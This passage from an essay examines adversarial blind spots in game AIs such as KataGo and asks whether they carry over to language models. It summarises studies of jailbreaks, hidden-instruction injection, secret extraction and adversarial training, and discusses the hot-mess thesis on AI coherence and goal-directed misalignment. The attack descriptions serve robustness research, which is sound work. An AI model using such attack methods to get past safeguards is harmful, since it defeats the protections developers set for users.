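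Bowling and colleagues used this approach in 2015 to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. A best response to their strategy gains less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. For no-limit hold'em, a larger game, Moravčík and colleagues built DeepStack, which solves the part of the game just ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later positions. The local best response that had beaten the older programs lost to DeepStack.

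Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, is far larger still. Perolat and colleagues (2022) trained their program DeepNash with regularised Nash dynamics, which lowers a player's reward when it moves away from a reference strategy. This stops the players from endlessly cycling through strategies that counter each other. Once they have settled, the strategy they have reached becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory the successive references approach an equilibrium, but a neural network only approximates each step.

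*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess that uses a different approach. In this variant, players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred before each move. From these it builds a smaller game that also reflects what the opponent might not know. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for this game with a fast form of regret minimization, adds promising continuations, and repeats both steps until time runs out.

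Obscuro then chooses at random among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. Some randomness is essential because an opponent could exploit a predictable player who has hidden information. But too much randomness weakened Obscuro's play. The standard version scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version that could randomise more freely.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varying skill and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player, who had a night to study the first ten. This partly tested whether a person could find a blind spot, but ten games are far fewer than the million or so that the adversary played against KataGo. The theoretical guarantees don't fully cover Obscuro either. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the positions it leaves out to save computation could sometimes matter.

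### How researchers measure exploitability now

In small games, researchers can calculate the best response exactly. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) does this throughout training for Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and two miniature forms of poker, by working backwards from the end of the game. Li and colleagues calculate it with linear programming, and average how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. They also warn that tests against a fixed set of opponents can favour brittle programs, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves.

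In larger games, researchers usually train a best response, as the attackers of KataGo did, which gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that learned with the method used for Stratego. In a small three-player version, one learner played against two fixed copies of Solly. It earned about 1.0 units a round against copies trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly had become harder to exploit, but the learner could still profit.

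The computation needed for such tests can grow quickly. *VGC-Bench* (2025) evaluates programs for competitive Pokémon, where each player brings a team of creatures. It requires a separate best response for every team the program has trained with.

A local best response takes less computation. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), also about Pokémon, this opponent receives the program's strategy at every decision and picks the best reply according to a fixed evaluation of the resulting positions. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the reply gained an average of 0.0004 per decision when the program randomised its moves using the probabilities from its equilibrium calculation. It gained 0.117 when the program always played its most probable move, as it did in the main evaluations.

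The researchers also gave the program a tree search that doesn't calculate an equilibrium. This version did about as well as the other against fixed opponents, but the local best response could exploit it regardless of how it chose its moves. The two versions therefore differed greatly in exploitability, even though their results against fixed opponents were similar.

The figure of 0.0004 measures the opponent's gain according to the model's own estimates, so it shows that the program's choices fit those estimates, not that the estimates are right. KataGo's blind spot is an error in its estimates. A local best response that evaluated positions with KataGo's network would probably not attack a ring, because the network rates the ring as safe. An adversary that learns from the final results of games can find such an error.

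### Training against many opponents

Another way to find blind spots is to train against a varied population of strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, starts with a few strategies and records in a table how each does against the others. It uses the table to calculate an equilibrium, which is a mixture of the strategies so far, and trains a new strategy to beat that mixture. It then adds the new strategy to the table and repeats the process. If each new strategy were an exact best response, the process would end at an equilibrium of the full game.

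PSRO takes a lot of computation because every round needs a new training run and the payoff table grows with the square of the number of strategies. Going from 10 strategies to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. In the worst case, PSRO has to add almost every strategy in the game before it finishes.

AlphaStar's training league worked on a similar principle. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) trained three main agents, one for each of the game's races, alongside nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters practised only against the main agents, and six looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Exploiters did not have to become good all-round players, because their victories exposed weaknesses that the main agents could then correct. All 12 agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors, and the league accumulated almost 900 versions of them.

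The resulting program ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but this again measures average performance. DeepMind has not released the program, so outsiders cannot train an adversary against it as they did against KataGo.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained exploiters against fighting-game programs that had learned by various methods, including a league and PSRO. Almost all the programs that had learned in two-player games were harder to exploit than one that had learned in single-player mode. Practice against learning opponents helps, though this doesn't show that it removes every blind spot.

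Finding blind spots in cooperative games requires a different approach. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that self-play in these games avoids a partner's weaknesses, since exposing them would hurt both players. Programs can therefore play well with copies of themselves and badly with anyone else. An ordinary adversary is no use here because it can simply refuse to cooperate. The paper's method requires the adversary's strategy to be the best one for some possible partner, so that it exposes real misunderstandings rather than sabotaging the game.

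### Do the circles disappear among strong players?

Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games become more transitive as players improve, and compared such games to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where everyone plays terribly, wide in the middle, where players have many different tricks, and narrow again near perfect play. They concluded that a training population must be varied enough to cover the wide part, and that progress becomes easier above it.

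They supported this picture with mathematical arguments and with samples of strategies from real games. To divide a sample into levels, they calculated its Nash equilibrium, put the strategies in that equilibrium in the top level, removed them and repeated the process with the rest.

The Go results make an awkward sample for this method. Take KataGo at 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary that beats it in 97.3% of games, and an amateur who always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averages 0.946 against KataGo. The equilibrium makes all three players do equally well, which gives these proportions:

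$$p_{\text{KataGo}} : p_{\text{amateur}} : p_{\text{adversary}} = 1 : 0.946 : 1$$

KataGo and the adversary each get about 34%, and the amateur gets 32%. By this measure, all three belong at the top level, even though KataGo is thousands of Elo points stronger than the other two.

This result is consistent with the claim about perfect play. A perfect Go player would never lose when given the winning colour, so adding one to the sample would lower the standing of the other three. The result also doesn't show that strong players often beat each other in circles when they are all trying to play well. Wang and colleagues found their circle by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and samples of generally competent players would rarely include such an opponent.

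The result does weaken the claim as a reason to expect KataGo to be robust. KataGo is so far above human players that its games against them look transitive, but it is still far enough from perfect play that a weak player can beat it. High skill against ordinary opponents doesn't show that a program has reached the narrow part of the spinning top, near perfect play.

### Self-play, neural networks or size?

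Self-play doesn't inevitably produce blind spots. Regret minimization also learns from a program's games against itself, and in limit hold'em it produces a strategy against which even a best response gains almost nothing. Blind spots can also occur without neural networks, since the older poker programs had enormous weaknesses and didn't use them. DeepStack did use networks, and it withstood the attack that beat those programs.

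The size of the game comes closest to a common cause. If a game is small enough to work through, training can find and correct every profitable deviation. In a larger game, the program has to judge most situations by their similarity to others, whether it uses a neural network or groups of similar poker hands, and some of these judgments will be wrong. But size alone doesn't determine how exploitable a program is, because limit hold'em has more than 10<sup>17</sup> possible states and the two Pokémon programs differed greatly in how exploitable they were at the same game.

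The training method affects which errors survive. Simple self-play corrects errors that a similar opponent punishes, while equilibrium methods and leagues search more widely but need more computation. A fair test for Go would be to train a program of KataGo's strength with a league or an equilibrium method, then attack it with as much computation as Wang and colleagues used against KataGo. No one appears to have published such a test, so it is unclear how much of KataGo's weakness a better training method would have prevented.

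## Does the result carry over to general-purpose AI systems?

The researchers who tried to repair KataGo expect general-purpose systems to be harder to protect. Their main example is chatbots, which run on large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text). In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 news report in Scientific American, Adam Gleave, who led the work, says that if researchers cannot solve the problem in Go, there is "little prospect" of soon patching jailbreaks in ChatGPT. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give harmful information its developers trained it to withhold. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told the magazine that the study was some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly.

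Language models have weaknesses that people can exploit. The Go result might help predict whether these weaknesses will fade as models grow, train against attacks and reason for longer, or persist as KataGo's has.

### Is Go an easy case or a special one?

The argument from Go is that several serious attempts to build a robust Go program have failed despite unusually good conditions, so similar attempts will probably fail for language models, which work under worse conditions.

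The first premise rests on the advantages of Go described earlier: KataGo's large margin over humans, the limit on an attacker's moves, and the game's adversarial nature. Tseng and colleagues add that the defenders had a clear goal. People can recognise a cyclic attack and tell a novice how to stop it, so a superhuman program should be able to learn the defence.

KataGo's large margin over human players is the most convincing of these advantages. If high average strength removed blind spots, KataGo should have none by now, and few language models are as far ahead of people at anything as KataGo is at Go. The limit on legal moves matters less than it seems, because a few hundred choices a turn still lead to more positions than any program can examine.

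The adversarial nature of Go may even have made KataGo more vulnerable, because it let the program learn from games against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this self-play caused the blind spot. If they are right, language models mostly avoid the problem, because they learn first from text that people wrote.

KataGo also lacks several things that might protect a language model. Its network is small by comparison, and it learned only from the results of its own games. It can't put the rule for counting liberties into words and check its judgment against that rule. It also doesn't learn during play, so a KataGo-based program could keep losing ring-shaped groups to the same person. A language model can read a warning about a trick before it starts work, and a reasoning model can check its own answer and find the mistake.

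This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the second look is more reliable than the first. KataGo's search is also a second look, and it depends on the same network that made the original error. A language model's reasoning likewise comes from the network that might be wrong. Some researchers have measured whether reasoning avoids the problem.

### Larger models and training against attacks

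*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) first examined how a language model's size affects its resistance to attack. The researchers, mostly from FAR AI, tested two families of models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They adapted most of the models to sort text, for example into spam and legitimate email, because this makes it easy to tell when an attack has worked. They then used automated attacks that added text to correctly sorted inputs to try to change the model's answer.

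Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against a model one-fiftieth its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

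Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and then trained it on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

The protection was weaker against attacks that differed from those in training. The models had trained on attacks that added text at the end of the input. When the added text came slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably safe. KataGo had similar trouble with rings of a new shape, but in language models, size at least helped against small changes to the attack.

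The team also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. The trend on the spam task has roughly the form

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where *s* was below 1 for every model size tested. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. The attacker therefore gains whenever both sides double their spending.

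But the trends for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computing power than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and it is a long extrapolation from models that are small by current standards. Most of their tests also involved classifying text and used a single method of defence, whereas companies can combine several, such as separate filters for a model's inputs and outputs.

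These results support the Go researchers' view that greater ability does not by itself bring robustness, but they give more reason to hope that training can improve it. The Go experiments did not compare defences across network sizes in this way, so they could not have revealed a similar trend.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra reasoning makes attacks fail. They used two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

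In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had written. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attack tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The result was similar in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read. The researchers had not trained the models against any of these attacks, so the improvement came from the extra reasoning alone.

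Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each level's prompts at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
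| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People had to work about twice as hard at the highest level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded. The averages are rough because each comes from only 20 successes, and the middle three levels hardly differ.

Longer reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker sought help with misuse, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The attacker often rephrased a request to remove its harmful purpose, and answering the new version might not have broken any rule. Such cases are poor evidence of a blind spot because it is unclear whether the model made a mistake, whereas KataGo clearly makes one when it loses a ring of stones.

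Reasoning also introduced new weaknesses. An attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less than usual, which made other attacks more effective. Models could also get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 openly available models, with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of instructions hidden in other text at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success rate in protecting a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. As in OpenAI's study, refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

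The picture reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning and benefits from what it contains. Suppose that each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one such token in a chain of *L* tokens is then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful token}) \ge 1-(1-p)^{L}$$

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. They caution that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after a secret only needs to read it, but someone who wants the model to take a particular action may gain nothing if the model merely mentions it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because some models use outside tools while they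 reason.

The gains seem to come mainly from applying a rule the model already has, and KataGo had no such rule. In the tests with hidden instructions, the prompt told the models to ignore any other instructions, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped the models notice and follow that rule.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) generalizes this idea, hypothesizing that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Models that were already robust gained the most from extra reasoning, and less robust ones gained more once the researchers weakened the attack. If the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning will help least against blind spots like KataGo's, which involve situations that training rarely covered. However, the experiments did not test such a blind spot.

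All these measurements come from models at least a year older than the best ones of October 2026. They show which conditions make reasoning useful, but their success rates are not estimates for current systems.

### Ordinary gaps and gaps that an opponent searches for

A model can also fail without any opponent, and people have long pointed to tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI systems. These ordinary gaps have been closing fast, which is a reason not to group KataGo's blind spot with them.

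*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a test built around such gaps. The test consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept only games that people without special training could solve. There are 135 games in total, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

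The score depends on how many moves a system needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each completed level it is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

so a system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 receives only 1%. The best scores under comparable conditions rose quickly during 2026, starting from the one that The Decoder reported at the launch in March:

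| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations. In that test, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Every leading system had scored below 1% on this task in March, so it went from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in six months, at least with this supporting software.

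Some of this progress may be specific to the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The contrast was even sharper in an earlier experiment, in which Opus 4.6 used software hand-built for one ARC-AGI-3 game and scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

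These examples resemble KataGo's repairs, which worked on known kinds of ring and failed on new ones. But they show ordinary gaps, because nobody designed the unfamiliar games around the errors of the model that failed. An opponent finds and exploits the other kind of gap by repeatedly testing one system, keeping whatever makes it fail, and steering it back into those situations. David Wu made the same distinction when he told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

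A benchmark can easily miss the second kind. Suppose that a model fails badly in one game out of every 10,000 that a designer might produce. A test of 135 randomly chosen games would contain none of the bad ones with probability

$$(1-0.0001)^{135} \approx 0.987$$

The model could get a perfect score and still lose every time to an opponent who knew how to bring about the games it plays badly. A low score is also a poor measure of exploitability, because a model can be weak at a task without having a specific flaw that an opponent could target.

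ARC Prize makes no claim about such opponents. It notes that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and that a high score does not prove general intelligence.

The progress on ARC-AGI-3 is indirectly relevant to the dispute about Go. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the rules of each game, and in a version of the test that let it run code, it checked its predictions against what happened. A system that does this might notice that an opponent keeps building a strange shape and treat it as a possible threat, which KataGo never did. But it would need some sign that its judgment was wrong while there was still time to act. In a cyclic attack, there is usually no such sign until KataGo's ring of stones is already lost.

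### What evidence would settle it

Existing studies of language models have given attackers far less opportunity than the Go researchers had. The automated attacker in the OpenAI study could make at most 25 attempts at each problem, while the cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, so attacks that failed in the study might have succeeded with many more attempts. In another part of the study, attackers could directly adjust the numbers that represent text inside the model, which ordinary users can't do. Longer reasoning still helped the model resist in nearly every task, but attackers with no limit on these adjustments soon succeeded almost every time.

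A closer comparison would use a task with a clear right answer that ordinary people reliably find. The attacker would have unlimited use of a fixed copy of a leading reasoning model and would report the computation it used as a share of the model's training computation. Puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would suit this well. A program could keep altering a game until the model failed, then discard any version that people found difficult. The developers would then train the model on the remaining games, and the search would start again.

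The Go result would carry over to general-purpose AI systems if an attacker with few resources could find a whole class of failures, if most of those failures persisted when the model reasoned for longer, and if new variants kept appearing after each fix. The case would be stronger if the attack also worked on other models without further training, as it did in Go when the cyclic adversary won some games against programs it had never played. A handful of unrelated errors would not be enough, because an attacker could not rely on them.

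The result would look specific to Go if, in general-purpose systems, each repair made new failures harder to find, until finding them took more effort than defending against them, even for attackers who knew how the defence worked. A failed attack would be weak evidence on its own, because several defended versions of KataGo looked secure until a better adversary beat them. The result would also seem less likely to carry over if reasoning models recognised new variations of an attack after seeing a few examples, as people do with rings of stones in Go.

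Another test could use Go itself. A general-purpose model that played Go well and could reason in words would have most of the advantages that KataGo lacks. Researchers could train an adversary against such a model and see whether the model defends its rings, first without warning and then after reading a short explanation of the attack. If the model still lost its rings after the explanation, reasoning in words would protect it much less than critics of the Go argument suppose.

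## What do the blind spots show about the coherence of capable systems?

People who call an AI system coherent may mean any of three things. Capability coherence is how evenly a system's competence holds across the situations that can arise in its task. Goal coherence is how consistently its actions serve one set of aims. Conceptual coherence is how reliably its concepts stay correct across all the cases they cover, including rare ones. A system can have one of these and lack the others, as KataGo does in a cyclic game.

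KataGo has the same aim before and after the adversary sets the trap, since its search favours the moves with the best estimated chance of winning in both cases. KataGo also outputs its estimates. While the adversary surrounds the ring, it typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and a player who believed that could reasonably leave the ring alone. We need these estimates because almost any behaviour fits some aim if we are free to choose the beliefs behind it. For example, a player who wanted to lose the ring would also play elsewhere.

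The program's competence is much less even. It outplays every professional in ordinary games but fails to make a rescue that someone with a few months' experience might find. It also misjudges whether large rings are safe, probably because of the counting error discussed earlier, although it judges nearly every other group correctly.

### From a lost ring to a general claim

It is tempting to conclude from Kellin Pelrine's wins that highly capable systems are incoherent. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

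1. KataGo is highly capable, because it plays ordinary games of Go far better than any human.
2. An amateur can beat it repeatedly with one simple strategy, because it makes mistakes that a beginner would avoid.
3. A system that loses in this way is incoherent.
4. Other highly capable systems are like KataGo in this respect.

Therefore, highly capable systems are incoherent.

The experiments support the first two premises well. The third is true almost by definition of capability coherence. It is probably also true of conceptual coherence, because breaking the ring makes KataGo's error disappear. But it is false of goal coherence, because a program with a single fixed aim and one false belief would lose in the same way. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that capable systems have confused or conflicting aims.

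The fourth premise is uncertain. Several other Go programs have the same weakness, but they learned in much the same way as KataGo, and the evidence from other games and from language models is mixed. Without this premise, KataGo alone still supports the weaker conclusion that great average ability does not guarantee uniform competence.

In the discussion below the essay he wrote with colleagues, Adam Gleave recalls that about half the people who commented on his plans thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. He had expected KataGo to have some, but didn't know how hard they would be to find. After blocking the passing trick, the team considered cancelling the training run and kept it going only because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly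 rose. Gleave says the results lowered his estimate of how much robustness improves with scale.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The answer depends on which human strategies count. Let *w(h)* be KataGo's win rate against a strategy *h* that a human can carry out. "Superhuman" can then mean either of two things:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\,[w(h)]>\tfrac12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{h\in H} w(h)>\tfrac12$$

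*D*, on the left, is the mix of strategies that the best players ordinarily use. *H*, on the right, contains every strategy that any human could play. KataGo easily meets the condition on the left but fails the one on the right, because *H* includes the cyclic attack.

Wu's description of strong Go programs as superhuman on average, but not in the worst case, matches these formulas. Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". This is a good description, but what is typical can change. If everyone on a Go server learned the cyclic attack, KataGo might typically lose there without getting any worse at Go.

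The title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the stricter meaning of "superhuman". The author first described Go as "unsolved" in the title, but changed it after readers objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play. No program has come close to doing that for Go. When a newcomer asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, another reader replied that the program was still strongly superhuman unless its opponent knew about the weakness.

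KataGo fails both the stricter standard and the milder one that Tseng and colleagues proposed, which requires only that a program avoid game-losing mistakes that an ordinary player would not make. The stricter standard may seem unfair, because human champions may also have blind spots, and nobody has played a million games against a frozen copy of one to look for them.

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks the main lesson of the result is that we don't fully understand the AI systems we build. He told Scientific American that the result might superficially suggest that people have some lasting advantage over machines. That inference would be wrong.

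### Do capable learners arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will converge on them. For example, a learner that starts with a slightly wrong concept of a tree should move towards the right one. If the hypothesis is true, advanced AI systems will share many human concepts, which would make it easier to specify what we want from them.

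The online essay counts KataGo as evidence against this hypothesis. Go has few concepts, and liberties, live groups and dead groups are among the most basic. The essay's author had been certain that the programs would learn them robustly. KataGo instead learned something similar that works in normal games but fails under attack. One commenter called this a big strike against the hypothesis, because KataGo had settled on a concept very close to the right one and stayed there. Go should also have been an easy case, since its rules define a liberty exactly.

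Wu replied that a Go program could learn either of two simple concepts. One is the number of different empty points next to a group. The other is the running total described earlier, with a correction for empty points that touch the group in several places. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second takes less work to compute. The two rarely give different results in ordinary games, so a small difference in how easily a network learns each one could determine which it learns. On this view, how natural a concept is depends partly on the learner and its experience.

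Another commenter suggested that natural concepts exist but are hard to find. But if a corrupted version is just as easy to find, it is unclear what makes the true concept natural. The commenter accepted that the result weakens the idea that learners converge automatically, but thought KataGo had almost learned the right concept and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer.

Others thought the attack supported the hypothesis. The adversary had learned Go from scratch, yet people could describe its plan in terms of live groups and capturing races. The essay's author pointed out that it could instead have won with a series of reasonable-looking moves that KataGo answered badly, without any strategy a human could identify. This support is weak, however, because people can describe the plan in these terms whether or not the adversary's network represents it that way.

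The similar failures of other programs are more informative. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a program that FAR AI built with a transformer also misjudge rings. These programs converged on the same wrong concept, which may be because they all learned by self-play. This is stronger evidence against the hope that machines will share our concepts than against the idea that they will share concepts with one another.

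How serious this is depends on the number of errors. The essay's author would not have been very worried if KataGo had the right concepts and one or two bugs, but would have been very worried if new exploits kept appearing after every repair. The later experiments look more like the second case, at least for programs trained the way KataGo was.

### The hot-mess thesis

The claim that capable systems have inconsistent aims has a separate origin. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence (2023). This contradicts an assumption behind the common argument that a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, namely that such a system would pursue its goals with extreme consistency.

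He gave several reasons. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, the cause is usually some detail of the wording or random chance, and almost never a clear goal of their own. More generally, acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint on a complex system, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex.

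To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 well-known people, organisms, institutions and machine learning models. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

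The survey measures what a small group of similar people think, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot experiment. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He also suggests that people may mistake purposes they don't understand for a lack of purpose. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand less of what it does.

Even if the thesis is right, greater intelligence could make an agent more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a fraction of 0.9 scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.5 scores 50. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) argues that asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings is more useful than asking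 how coherent it is.

KataGo consistently pursues one aim, so it is not a hot mess in this sense. But it casts doubt on one reassuring part of the thesis, Sohl-Dickstein's argument that an incoherent system is less likely to take people by surprise because its incoherence will be obvious at every stage of development. KataGo's uneven competence was not obvious even after years of public use.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

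A later experiment used measurements instead of opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked AI models the same questions many times and measured how much their errors varied. Sohl-Dickstein was a co-author, and most of the work took place in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic.

The method splits a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Adding up over all questions *i*, the paper defines

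$$\text{error}_i=\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i,\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Consider a model that repeatedly writes code to pass a single automatic test and succeeds with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its error is 1 − *p*, which splits into

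$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore simply *p*:

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is the most reliable of the three and also the most "incoherent". This is possible because the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how often it makes them.

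Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models, or small versions of them, in the summer of 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

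The clearest result is that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Differences in difficulty between questions could explain this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

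Model size had no such regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

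Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that bias could still dominate if developers train a system towards a poorly chosen goal, a case their tasks did not test.

### What the measurements leave open

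The strongest criticism is that this kind of incoherence has little to do with aims. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a powerful system with very little variance and even less bias. The system hardly ever fails, but it counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, the larger models' errors became more consistent or stayed about the same.

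He also objects to the network experiment. The small networks had a large bias because they were not good enough at the task, which is not evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a different goal. KataGo's ring error supports his point. KataGo has this bias while still playing to win, so a consistent error is not necessarily a sign of a wrong goal.

A commenter on RobertM's essay raised the separate objection that a measure that treats variation as error would penalise the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which is to choose at random. This doesn't affect the paper's main results, because its questions have definite right answers, but it limits how far the measure could apply to behaviour in general.

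*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) questions the comparison between attempts at the same question. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain could justify more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. *From drift to hot mess failures* (2026) accepts the criticism of the broader claims but argues that the narrower finding still matters in practice because variable errors get worse over long chains of actions.

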